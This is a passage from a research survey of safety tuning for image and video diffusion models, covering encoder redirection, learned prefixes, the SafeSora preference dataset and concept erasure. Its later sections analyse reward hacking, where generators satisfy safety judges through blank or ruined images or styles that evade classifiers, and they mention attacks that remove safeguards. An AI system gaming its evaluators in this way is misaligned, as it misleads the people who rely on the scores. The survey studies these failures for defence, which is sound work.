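Tuning did much more damage to CLIP's other abilities. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and Safe-CLIP on 11 image-classification datasets without training either model on them. Average accuracy was 74.3% for CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. They trace the loss to two features of Safe-CLIP's training.

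Each unsafe caption has one fixed safe target, and the match is often poor because the language model may have changed most of the sentence. The contrastive term also treats every other photograph in the batch as wrong, even one that fits the caption better. For example, if an unsafe caption has a similarity of 0.20 to its assigned photograph, 0.28 to a better-fitting safe photograph and 0.05 to an unrelated one, with $\tau=0.1$, their shares of the sum in the formula are 29%, 65% and 6%. The push away from a wrong photograph is proportional to its share, so training pushes the caption away from the better match about ten times as hard as from the unrelated photograph.

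SafeR-CLIP makes three changes. Before training, the original text encoder compares each unsafe caption with every safe caption in the dataset, and the most similar one becomes its target. The batch of wrong answers shrinks to one, the caption's own unsafe image $v^*$:

$$\log\Big(1+e^{\cos(T(t^*),V_0(v^*))-\cos(T(t^*),V_0(\hat v))}\Big)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the photograph paired with the new target. The loss falls as the unsafe caption moves closer to the safe photograph relative to the unsafe image, and it uses no other images. Finally, training starts with pairs whose two captions are already similar and adds harder ones over the first three of nine epochs.

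SafeR-CLIP raised classification accuracy from Safe-CLIP's 52.2% to 60.2%. A third model, trained only on ViSU's safe captions and photographs, without redirection, reached 67.3%. About 7 of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP lost therefore seem to come from fine-tuning on this data, and about 15 from redirection. SafeR-CLIP reduced the loss from redirection to about 7 points. On a new test set of closely matched pairs, it also retrieved the right safe photograph for an unsafe caption 79.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP.

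SafeR-CLIP made image generation hardly any safer than Safe-CLIP did. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, the unsafe rate was 37.1% untuned, 16.1% with a Safe-CLIP encoder that Yousaf and colleagues had retrained under their own settings, and 16.0% with SafeR-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP's gain in classification did not carry over to following prompts either. In a later study of lost structure in text encoders, Yousaf and colleagues tested whether images contain the details in their prompts, and scored SafeR-CLIP at 60.7, Safe-CLIP at 60.1 and the untuned model at 76.3. One reason may be that CLIP's training compares whole captions by a single summary vector, whereas Stable Diffusion's denoiser uses a separate vector for each word, so improving the summary vector may not improve the word vectors.

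### ShieldCLIP: checking which half is unsafe

Safe-CLIP labels every generated caption and image unsafe based on its source. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the Safe-CLIP group, checked this assumption on a new dataset of 195,000 sets covering 578 harmful concepts. Automatic classifiers labelled each generated caption and image separately.

| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs |
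|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% |

Under the old labelling, 47.7% of the pairs would have had at least one wrong label, and training would have moved harmless captions or images. ShieldCLIP redirects only what the classifiers label unsafe. The new labels also contain errors, since people agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the image labels.

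With ShieldCLIP, Stable Diffusion 1.4's unsafe rate on I2P fell from 38.1% to 3.5%, which is lower than the two classifiers' 6% false-positive rate in the AlignGuard study. The rate may be so low partly because the encoder moves many I2P prompts towards the everyday scenes in COCO and a similar photo collection, which supplied all its safe targets.

### PromptSafe: a learned prefix with a gate

The lightest approach leaves the text encoder's weights unchanged too. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a soft prompt, a short string of numbers that doesn't correspond to any words, and puts it in front of the encoded prompt.

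Their training data is all text. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts into safe ones, and Jing and colleagues kept a pair only if the two prompts were similar enough in meaning and the safe one produced a safe image. That left 572 pairs. Training gives the frozen denoiser random static with no real image in it, so its noise estimate depends mainly on the prompt. Let $\epsilon^u$ be the estimate under the unsafe prompt, $\epsilon^s$ the estimate under the safe rewrite, and $\tilde\epsilon^u$ the estimate under the unsafe prompt with the prefix. The main loss is

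$$\max\big(0,\;\|\tilde\epsilon^u-\epsilon^s\|^2-\|\tilde\epsilon^u-\epsilon^u\|^2+M\big)$$

The first loss reaches zero once the prefix brings the estimate closer to the safe estimate than to the unsafe one by a margin $M$. A second loss keeps the estimate for safe prompts the same with and without the prefix.

A fixed prefix would still affect every prompt, so a small classifier called the gate gives each prompt a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the prefix by that score, so a harmless prompt gets almost no prefix. (The paper defines the gate's training label for harmless prompts as 1, which would reverse this and is probably a misprint.) The gate is largely responsible for preserving ordinary images. When Jing and colleagues removed it from the full system, the CLIPScore fell from 26.34 to 22.55.

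Jing and colleagues trained one prefix for each of four kinds of content (sexual, violent, political and disturbing) and used all four together. The average unsafe rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 38.19% to 2.36%, with no measurable increase in generation time. PromptGuard, an earlier prefix method that needs edited images for training, reached 6.22%. These rates come from a different classifier than Q16 and NudeNet, so they can't be compared directly with the Safe-CLIP results. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 200 images per category, where a rate of 1.99% would mean four images.

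The gate is also vulnerable to attack. When an attacker with access to the model's internals altered the prompt's embedding to cause misclassification, the gate detected 70% of harmful prompts instead of 99%, and the unsafe rate rose from 6.25% to 11.00%. The gate also misclassified more harmless prompts as harmful.

### Where to store the change

ShieldCLIP tests many methods on the same prompts. The table gives their unsafe rates on I2P, in percent, grouped by the part of the model each method changes.

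| Part changed | Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untuned | 38.1 | 33.6 |
| Text encoder | Safe-CLIP | 21.8 | 8.2 |
| Text encoder | SafeR-CLIP | 16.8 | – |
| Text encoder | DES | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Text encoder | ShieldCLIP | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Cross-attention layers | UCE | 24.3 | 38.8 |
| Cross-attention layers | Receler | 17.1 | – |
| Selected denoiser weights | SalUn | 30.6 | – |
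| Adapters on the denoiser | SPM | 25.6 | 21.9 |
| Adapters on the denoiser | AlignGuard | 11.4 | 8.7 |

The differences within each group are about as large as those between groups, so the training data and objective seem to matter at least as much as which part of the model is changed. Poppi and colleagues compared their own method with others, and some of the baselines may not have run under good conditions. For example, UCE made SDXL less safe than it was untuned, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

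*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of which component is changed. Its method, AdvUnlearn, trains a model against adversarial prompts while erasing a concept. An attack brought the concept back 64.79% of the time when AdvUnlearn changed the denoiser and 21.13% of the time when it changed the text encoder, which also gave a slightly better FID (19.34 against 19.88). This seems to contradict DUO's reasoning, but an encoder trained against many wordings should be harder to get around with new ones. Changing the text encoder does not by itself guarantee a usable model, because moving ESD's training there cut the attack's success rate to 3.52% but raised FID to 59.10, which means badly damaged images.

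#### Training cost

The text encoder in principle takes less compute to train than the image network because it is smaller. According to *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), a few small updates to it are enough to erase a concept. In practice, encoder methods that cover many kinds of harm still take considerable compute. ShieldCLIP required generating 195,000 images, then training on eight data-centre GPUs for the Stable Diffusion 1.4 encoder and 16 for the larger SDXL encoder. AlignGuard's adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 14 hours to train on one GPU. UCE needs no iterative training. PromptSafe's prefixes need the least data, with 298 kilobytes of text compared with 1,096 megabytes for PromptGuard.

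#### Carrying the change to another model

The clearest advantage of changing the text encoder is that the tuned encoder can be reused in other image generators. Safe-CLIP is trained without a diffusion model, and the tuned encoder still worked when Poppi and colleagues put it into Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports that an encoder with only its early layers changed also works in Flux, a newer generator, and in models that users have customized with LoRA adapters. PromptSafe's prefix, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, also worked on 1.5, which has the same text encoder, but was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL.

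A generator with two text encoders, such as SDXL, needs both of them tuned. DES moves unsafe prompts away from their original embeddings, but its checkpoint for SDXL's larger encoder covered only sexual content. This probably explains why its unsafe rate was higher on SDXL (16.3%) than on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (3.9%).

Changes to the cross-attention layers or the rest of the denoiser work only for one model and its close relatives. AlignGuard trained new adapters for SDXL, and DUO had to tune Stable Diffusion 3 separately.

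#### Undoing the change

Claims about how easily someone with the weights can undo a change to the text encoder rest mostly on argument. Poppi and colleagues consider Safe-CLIP safer than a filter because nobody can disable it just by editing the code that runs the model. They also merge the LoRA adapters into the encoder, so recipients do not get the original weights. But the original CLIP encoder is public, and Safe-CLIP was designed to replace it without further adaptation. Anyone can therefore swap the original back in just as easily, and the model will generate what it did before because the denoiser never changed.

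If developers tune only a standard public text encoder, a user can remove the protection by downloading the original encoder and swapping it in. This hardly matters for Stable Diffusion, because the whole untuned model is already public, but it matters for a new generator whose developers tune it before its first release. If they instead tune the denoiser, including its cross-attention layers, and merge the changes into the weights, users have no original to restore, and an attacker has to retrain the model or find inputs that get past the tuning. A separate adapter or PromptSafe's prefix is even easier to remove than a tuned encoder, because the user can leave it out.

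When a company runs the generator on its own servers, users cannot swap any of these parts, so the encoder's low compute requirements and portability matter more. A developer can also change both networks. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* reports that combining its tuned encoder with denoiser-based erasure works better than using either alone. If a user then restored the public encoder, the changes to the denoiser would remain.

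## SafeSora: human judgments of helpful and harmless video

*SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses human judgments of video, whereas the systems described so far either assume that the safe image in a pair is the better one or rely on automatic scores. The Peking University group behind it believes it is the first dataset of human preferences between generated videos. It has 14,711 prompts, 57,333 clips and 51,691 comparisons between two clips for the same prompt. Annotators judged each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

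A video generator works much like the image generators above, except that it denoises a whole block of frames together.

### Prompts and clips

About 45% of the prompts came from real users. Dai and colleagues scraped 5,203 of them from four Discord channels where people type requests to video generators, and took 1,349 harmful ones from VidProM, a public collection of video prompts. They wrote the remaining 8,159 themselves, partly by rewriting prompts for image generators, to balance the kinds of content. GPT-4 classified 48.6% of all the prompts as likely to lead to a harmful video.

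The clips came from three commercial services (Pika, FullJourney and Mootion) and two open models (VideoCrafter2 and Hotshot-XL). The abstract gives the number of generators as four, but the text lists these five. Users' requests are often too short to produce a good video, so a language model first expanded the prompt for 42% of the clips. Hotshot-XL's clips are only 8 frames long, and VideoCrafter2's are only 16.

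### Two judgments for each pair

The 28 annotators worked full-time for a data-labelling company. For helpfulness, they first compared the two clips on four points and then gave an overall preference:

- **Instruction following:** whether the clip shows what the prompt asked for.
- **Correctness:** whether things move as physics requires and have their normal shape.
- **Informativeness:** whether something actually happens, as opposed to the camera panning across a still scene.
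- **Aesthetics:** which clip looks better.

To judge harmlessness, annotators first checked each clip against 12 categories of harm: sexual content, animal abuse, child abuse, crime, debated social issues, drugs and weapons, insulting or hateful behaviour, violence and gore, racial discrimination, other discrimination, terrorism and organized crime, and other harm. Then they chose the safer clip.

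Annotators judged each clip together with its prompt. A clip of a man holding a syringe could show a doctor, but it counts as harmful if the prompt asked for drug use. Q16 and NudeNet classify images without the prompt, so they would miss this harm. Annotators gave 23.7% of the clips at least one harm label.

Annotators pick the safer of two clips even when both are harmful, which the annotation guide illustrates with two sexually explicit clips. Tuning a generator on these choices alone would therefore sometimes train it towards harmful video. Developers can avoid this by dropping any pair in which both clips have a harm label, as SafeDPO does for language models.

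### How often the judgments conflict

On potentially harmful prompts, the helpfulness preference contradicted the harmlessness preference in 53.39% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two goals conflict, as they do in language models. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since two unrelated judgments would disagree half the time.

One reason may be that the generators were poor at following prompts. If neither clip shows the harmful content, choosing the safer one is close to arbitrary. The annotation guide may also mix the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, because its aesthetics criterion penalizes disgusting or horrible images, so a gory clip can lose on helpfulness too.

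Helpfulness and harmlessness will probably conflict more as generators improve. Instruction following had by far the strongest correlation with overall helpfulness (0.85), and a video that follows a harmful instruction well shows the harm. Dai and colleagues also gave four open generators 300 harmful prompts and found that most of the harmless clips were harmless because the generator had failed to follow the prompt. Among these generators, VideoCrafter2 was more helpful but less harmless than the older ModelScope.

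Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness preserve this conflict in the data. If annotators gave only a single preference, they would have to resolve the conflict themselves, and the data would not record how. With two labels, a developer can decide how much weight to give each, as SC-DPO does with its two automatic scores.

The paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators. A quality-control team reviewed the annotators' work, and Dai and colleagues spot-checked 20% of it. They also marked a comparison as invalid if the annotator had called a clip with a harm label safer than one without. They warn that harm labels vary with culture and education, and recommend using the data only for research until someone has established whose values it represents.

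### Models trained on the judgments

Dai and colleagues trained three models on the data, all based on Video-LLaVA, a language model that accepts video. Each takes the prompt and eight frames per clip as input. The moderation model labels a single clip as harmful or not. The reward and cost models each give a clip a score. Both learn from the pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model from helpfulness preferences and the cost model from harmlessness preferences.

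| Judge | What it predicts | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation model | whether a clip is harmful | 82.94% |
| Cost model | which of two clips is safer | 72.41% |
| Reward model | which of two clips is more helpful | 65.29% |

Random guessing would agree with the human labels 50% of the time on the two comparisons. It would probably do about as well on moderation, because Dai and colleagues tested that only on clips for potentially harmful prompts, and roughly half of those clips are likely to be harmful. They consider the judge's agreement with people on the comparisons similar to the agreement between people in language-model studies. Without knowing how often the annotators agreed with each other, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 28% or 35% is the judge's error and how much is noise in the labels.

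SafeSora then used the reward and cost models to tune two parts of a video system. The first was a prompt refiner, a small language model (Llama 2 with 7 billion weights) that rewrites the user's request before the generator sees it. For each training prompt, the refiner wrote five versions. VideoCrafter2 made a clip from each version and from the original, and the reward and cost models scored all six clips. The refiner then trained on the prompt that produced the clip with the best combined score.

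Tuning the generator worked in a similar way. The refiner rewrote the prompts, VideoCrafter2 made several clips from each, and the program paired the best-scoring clips with the original prompts. VideoCrafter2 then trained on these pairs as ordinary examples, for less than an hour on eight GPUs.

Helpfulness scores rose clearly, but harmlessness scores hardly moved. One possible reason is that about half of the prompts were harmless to begin with, so their clips had little room to become safer. Another is that training used only the winning clip, whereas Diffusion-DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected one. If every candidate for a prompt is harmful, the generator still learns to make harmful clips. Dai and colleagues describe their training methods as basic checks that the data is usable, and say that the methods cope badly with the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

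SafeSora also points out that a video model has no natural way to refuse. A language model can decline and explain why, but a video generator has to produce some video, and no video is both safe and what a harmful prompt asks for. AlignGuard tried image versions of a refusal, which worked less well than safe scenes.

### What video adds to the problem

#### Harm that appears only in motion

Some harmful clips consist of frames that each look innocent. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that 110 participants would block 70.6% of such clips, but only 16.0% when the same frames were shown in random order. A classifier that scores every frame separately and keeps the worst score gives both versions the same result. If such a classifier labelled the training pairs, preference tuning could not teach a generator to avoid this kind of harm.

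Video generators that start from a supplied image have a related difficulty, because the same first frame can lead to a harmless or a harmful video. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) gives the example of hands beside a knife, which can begin a cooking video or a violent one depending on the prompt.

Frame-by-frame checks work better for content that is visible in a single frame. *T2VUnlearning* (2025), a concept-erasure method for video, measures nudity as the share of frames that NudeNet flags, and reduces that share by over 76%.

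#### Less reliable judges

Dai and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge the clips from still frames. It agreed well with the annotators on which clips were harmful, probably because one frame is usually enough to tell. It agreed poorly with them when choosing between two clips, and adding more frames lowered the agreement towards 50%.

*MJ-VIDEO* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in other models. InternVL2-26B, an open vision-language model, was right about the safety of a single clip 84% of the time but picked the safer of two clips only 20% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 84% and 0%. These models often give both clips the same score, and the test counts a tie as wrong. The test was probably also small, since most of the comparison percentages are simple fractions such as one sixth or two fifths. Even so, a judge that cannot rank two clips is a poor source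 of preference labels or rewards.

#### Cost per clip

VideoCrafter2 took about 6 seconds on eight H800 GPUs to make one 16-frame clip, or 48 GPU-seconds. The refiner needs six clips for every prompt, so one pass through its roughly 9,000 training prompts would take about 720 GPU-hours, ten times what Kumar and colleagues used for their whole reinforcement-learning run on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Later studies use clips of 49 or 97 frames, which take even more computation, and people need longer to judge a video than a picture. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers adjust video models after their main training, lists the scarcity and expense of human judgments of motion among the field's main obstacles.

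#### Counterparts that match in motion

In a video pair, the safe clip has to match the unsafe one in movement as well as appearance, or the loss will also train the model to forget movements that appear only in the unsafe clip. SafeSora's pairs are not closely matched, because the two clips can come from different generators and have different numbers of frames, and one may come from a rewritten prompt. The pairs are better suited to training a reward model, which only has to rank clips, than to Diffusion-DPO.

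Rewriting the prompt carefully helps only partly. In *ConceptGuard* (2025), a system that detects risky requests to video generators, a language model rewrites unsafe prompts, following instructions to keep the narrative coherent and the tone uplifting. The clips from the original and rewritten prompts would therefore differ in mood, as AlignGuard's images do. Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *FOMO* that a small change early in denoising can also grow into a completely different scene by the last frame.

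Their method, a form of concept erasure, avoids making a safe video at all. It takes one partly denoised clip and runs the frozen generator on it twice, under the harmful prompt $c$ and under a safe version $c'$. Both runs start from the same clip, so they largely share its scene and movement. The training target for the generator's internal activations $H$ is then

$$H^* = H(c) + \alpha M\,\big(H(c') - H(c)\big)$$

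The mask $M$ is close to 1 where the harmful content is and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha=1$, a spot where the mask is 0.9 moves 90% of the way to the safe version, while a background spot at 0.1 moves only 10%. A second loss discourages changes to the rest of the scene. To remove an action such as running, the method applies the edit only in the parts of the network whose output varies most from frame to frame.

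Rudnik and colleagues tested this on HunyuanVideo, an open generator, with four sets of nudity prompts. The unsafe rate fell from 53% to 20%. ESD lowered it to 2%, but its videos were much less similar to the originals, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.65 for FOMO.

### Work since 2024

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering 2025 to October 2026, found no later study that tunes a video generator on preferences between harmful and safe clips, though companies may do this kind of training without publishing it. Li and colleagues still list safety among the open challenges for video generation. *Pulling The REINS* (Kundu, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports that most video models with public weights, unlike commercial ones, have no built-in safety measures, and that the few exceptions needed extensive safety training.

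Researchers use preference methods on video generators, but for goals other than safety. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) applies DPO to VideoCrafter2 to improve quality, but runs its safety experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) trains for smooth motion and prompt following, and leaves harmful content to moderation at deployment. *SafeVid* (2025) contains about 350,000 safety preference pairs, but they are written answers to questions about videos, for models that describe video rather than generate it.

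The closest successor to SafeSora's data is a benchmark by Tong and colleagues. It has 5,421 video pairs, 1,496 of them from SafeSora. Annotators compared each pair on safety and four other aspects, and could rate the two clips as equal, so they did not have to choose between two harmless ones. Tong and colleagues trained a reward model on these judgments and report that preference tuning with it improves generated videos. However, the reward model's overall score mixes safety with qualities such as sharpness, so a harmful clip that looks good could still score higher than a safe one.

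Work on video safety has mostly used other methods. *T2VShield* (2025) includes a training step that raises a generator's error on harmful clips while ordinary training continues on others. Park and colleagues' objection applies here, since without a matched safe clip the model may also forget the people and places in the harmful one. Kundu and colleagues add one fixed direction to the generator's internal activations during the first half of denoising, without changing its weights. They tested this on nine video models.

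Both Kundu and colleagues and Rudnik and colleagues use SafeSora to test their methods, not to train a generator. Its clips would make poor training targets for a newer model, which would learn to imitate weaker video from generators of 2024 or earlier. The licence also rules out commercial use. The human judgments could still train a model to judge clips from newer generators, though it would have learned only from older and often much shorter videos.

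## How a model can satisfy the safety judge without becoming safer

Automatic judges of video often cannot tell which of two clips is safer, and the judges of still images make errors too. Most safety studies use these judges to label training pairs, to supply rewards or to measure results, so tuning can improve a judge's score without improving the images. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, define it by comparing the tuned generator with the reference model. Let $\tilde R$ be the judge's score and $R$ the quality that people actually want. The score is open to gaming if some generator $\pi$ that earns the highest possible average $\tilde R$ has

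$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R]$$

In safety tuning, $R$ covers both whether the image is harmless and whether it is still usable. The score can therefore mislead when harmful content remains in a form the judge misses, or when the content is gone because the whole image is ruined. In an ordinary trade-off, the images really are safer but lose some quality, and separate measures show both changes.

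### SafeDiffusion-R1's comparison of rewards

Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several different rewards. The table shows NudeNet's average unsafe score on nudity prompts (from 0 to 1), along with FID and a CLIP score for how well the images match their prompts. These FIDs are much higher than the paper's figures for COCO captions, so they are comparable only with each other.

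| Reward | Harmless training prompts | Unsafe score | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Safe-CLIP reward | 2,000 | 0.700 | 91.84 | 28.41 |
| Safe-CLIP reward | 7,000 | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| Safe-CLIP reward | 100,000 | 0.816 | 93.27 | 28.23 |
| Safe-CLIP reward and LLaVA penalty | 7,000 | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| Negated prompt match | none | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
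| Steering reward | 7,000 | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The negated reward is the match between the image and the harmful prompt multiplied by −1, so images that match the prompt less get a higher reward. In the earlier example with two-dimensional embeddings, the explicit image would get −1.00, the safe version of the same scene −0.80 and the unrelated picture 0.60. Training therefore favours the unrelated picture. The reward also doesn't specify what a good image is. Kumar and colleagues report that the generator collapsed towards structureless images that matched no prompt, safe or unsafe.

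This ruined model ranks second in the table on unsafe score alone. Its failure showed up in FID and the CLIP score, but not in tests with NudeNet, a separate safety classifier that was not part of its reward.

The Safe-CLIP reward favours images that match harmless prompts and penalizes those that match harmful ones. Its results depend heavily on the training prompts. The run with 100,000 harmless prompts and 1,900 harmful ones gave a weak result, possibly because the harmful prompts made up only about 2% of the data. But a larger share did not always make the model safer. The run with 2,000 harmless prompts, where the harmful ones made up about half of the data, was also much less safe than the run with 7,000.

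Adding the LLaVA penalty made the model safer but raised FID further. The penalty sometimes fell on safe but borderline images, and the model occasionally produced distorted pictures. Kumar and colleagues also attribute the higher FID to the penalty being non-differentiable. This is unlikely, because GRPO never differentiates its reward.

The steering reward, which compares each image with a safer version of the prompt, gave the lowest unsafe score. Its FID was somewhat worse than the untuned model's, and its CLIP score was better. The result depends on the anchors, the descriptions that define the safe direction. One variant with a larger, more varied set of anchors scored only 10.8% on GenEval, which tests whether a generator draws the right objects in the right number, colour and position, compared with 42.08% for the untuned model.

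A possible cause is that the paper's longer list of safe anchors includes landscapes, still lifes, food and product photos, while the unsafe anchors describe bodies. The direction from the unsafe anchors to the safe ones may therefore lead away from people as well as from nudity. This explanation is tentative because the paper's appendix links the longer list to a different run.

Choosing between models by one classifier can also mislead. The variant that used only unsafe anchors scored better than the main model on NudeNet but much worse on Q16. Kumar and colleagues chose the steering strength by the nudity rate on validation prompts. This favours models whose images the nudity detector doesn't flag, even when the detector is not used in training.

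### Ways to raise the score

#### Blank or ruined images

Safety studies have directly observed models satisfying the judge without becoming safer. The negated reward is one example. In another, DUO's corrupted images under attack counted as successful defences because they contained no nudity. AlignGuard's experiment also shows that a model can become much safer by this measure when it is trained towards black images.

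#### Missing people and backgrounds

A generator could satisfy a nudity detector by drawing an empty room. This is only a hypothesis for safety tuning, and Kumar and colleagues did not count people before and after training. Similar losses of content have occurred with other rewards. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained generators on GenEval alone, and the generators drew the requested objects but simplified or omitted the backgrounds. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) also found simpler scenes when an object detector supplied the reward. Their generator, Janus-Pro, is not a diffusion model, but the rewards are of the same kind.

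#### Features that mislead one judge

Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS, the preference model behind SafeDiffusion-R1's reward, produced oversaturated colours. Under every reward they tried, the images also contained distorted objects, extra limbs and bodies merged with other things. To see why, they collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such flaws. HPS scored the image without them higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance.

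This matters for SafeDiffusion-R1 because a reward that barely changes when a body is malformed can do little to discourage malformed bodies. Training did not harm Janus-Pro in every respect, though, since all of the trained models scored higher for realism than the untuned one on a separate benchmark.

No safety study described here has shown a generator learning to hide harmful content from its judge. The gap between NudeNet and Q16 in the unsafe-anchor variant is weaker evidence of this, since Q16 covers many harms that NudeNet cannot detect. It could still happen, because some styles evade classifiers. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave harmful photographs an oil-painting style or arranged copies of them in a grid. NudeNet, Q16 and a third classifier generally recognized fewer of the images as harmful as the style grew stronger or the grid larger.

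#### Sameness across outputs

Training on a reward can reduce the variety of a generator's images, though the evidence here comes from rewards other than safety. When He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but their measure of variety among images from the same prompt fell from 21.84 to 15.6, and HPSv3, a preference score not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. Liang et al. found that generators trained on preference scores converged on recurring colours, styles and templates. A safety-tuned generator that answered every harmful prompt with the same pleasant portrait would get a very low unsafe rate, and a test that scores images one at a time would not detect the repetition.

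### How often the judges are wrong

Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images they had labelled by hand. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are harmful with the share of harmful images that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. The table covers the seven categories in I2P, and a dash means the classifier does not cover that category. GPT-4V and LLaVA are vision-language models.

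| Category | Q16 | NudeNet | LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.533 | – | 0.210 | 0.423 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | – | 0.189 | 0.681 |
| Violence | 0.648 | – | 0.550 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | – | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Sexual | – | 0.624 | 0.780 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | – | 0.800 | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | – | 0.519 | 0.780 |

Q16 and NudeNet together, the usual pair in safety studies, scored 0.665 on the categories they cover. NudeNet did worse on AI-generated images (0.596) than on real ones (0.650), probably because its training images were real photographs. GPT-4V was the best judge overall, but its score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the question.

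On hateful images, Q16 missed 30.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. These rates do not apply directly to tuned generators. AlignGuard's unsafe rate on hate prompts was only 6%, which would be impossible if Q16 had wrongly flagged 16.6% of its harmless images. Qu and colleagues collected their test images by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the harmless ones were often borderline. A tuned generator may mostly draw ordinary scenes, which are easier to classify.

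Other comparisons show large differences between judges. On one set of machine-written test prompts in *From Seed to Harvest*, NudeNet flagged 51% of the images, Q16 12% and Stable Diffusion's safety checker 1.5%. Without human labels, it is unclear which judge was right. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 400 generated images. The safety checker agreed with the labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion study on 73.5% and a moderation API on 89.2%.

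### Why fixed pairs are exposed too

Reinforcement learning lets a generator search for images that its judge overrates. Training on fixed pairs doesn't allow this search, but Lamba and colleagues point out that it still depends on a judgement of which image is better. If a classifier makes that judgement, its errors enter the training data.

Suppose that, for some prompt, the untuned generator draws a photographic nude 80% of the time, a painted nude 15% of the time and a clothed figure 5% of the time. The judge recognizes only the photographic nude, so the other two images earn the same higher reward. If that reward multiplies their probability by 20 before rescaling, the closed-form solution behind both kinds of tuning gives these results:

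| Image | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic nude | 80% | 17% |
| Painted nude | 15% | 62% |
| Clothed figure | 5% | 21% |

The unsafe rate measured by the judge falls from 80% to 17%, but the true rate falls only from 95% to 79%. Painted nudes remain three times as common as clothed figures because the judge's ratings do not favor either. Using the same judge for the final test would hide the problem.

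Park and colleagues used NudeNet both to check the training pairs for DUO's nudity experiments and to measure the defence rate. If NudeNet missed nudity in an edited image, the pair stayed in the data with that image marked as preferred, and the final test could miss the same kind of nudity. The 256 pairs are few enough to check by hand, which would remove this risk from the training data. Ruan and colleagues' UAScore has the same weakness, but their unsafe rates do not. AlignGuard is less exposed because no classifier labelled its pairs.

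In *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026), one model both generates images and judges whether they are harmful, and its judgements determine the training pairs. On 500 images, it counted about as many harmful ones as human judges did. However, the model and the people may have flagged different images, because misses and false alarms can cancel out in the totals.

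### Remedies

#### Held-out judges

A judge that had no part in training can expose gaming that the training judge misses, as HPSv3 did in He and colleagues' GenEval experiment. The check is stronger when the two judges work differently. Q16, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and HPSv2 all build on CLIP, whereas NudeNet does not. Rates also varied widely between classifiers in *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), which is a reason to report each one separately. No safety classifier will flag a blank image, so evaluations with a held-out judge also need to measure image quality and prompt following.

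#### Several rewards

Adding a reward for image quality lowers the total reward for ruined pictures, so Han and Lee included scores for appearance and prompt matching. Liang and colleagues found that combining GenEval with HPS brought back richer scenes and delayed reward gaming. With enough training, though, the model could still come to rely on shortcuts, so they recommend stopping training early. Hong and colleagues also found that combining rewards helped only partly. They then used about 200 example images to build a judge for visual flaws. It picked the better image in 80% of their test pairs, and adding it to training with HPS raised the realism score from 0.45 to 0.58.

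*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds two kinds of reward to counter known forms of gaming. One checks a single image for a fault, such as garbled text that nobody requested. The other compares the image with the frozen model's output for the same prompt, which can reveal gradual drift. In safety tuning, such a comparison could detect people disappearing from ordinary scenes. It would have to use harmless prompts, since the frozen model's output for a harmful prompt is the image that tuning is meant to prevent.

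#### Penalties for drifting from the reference model

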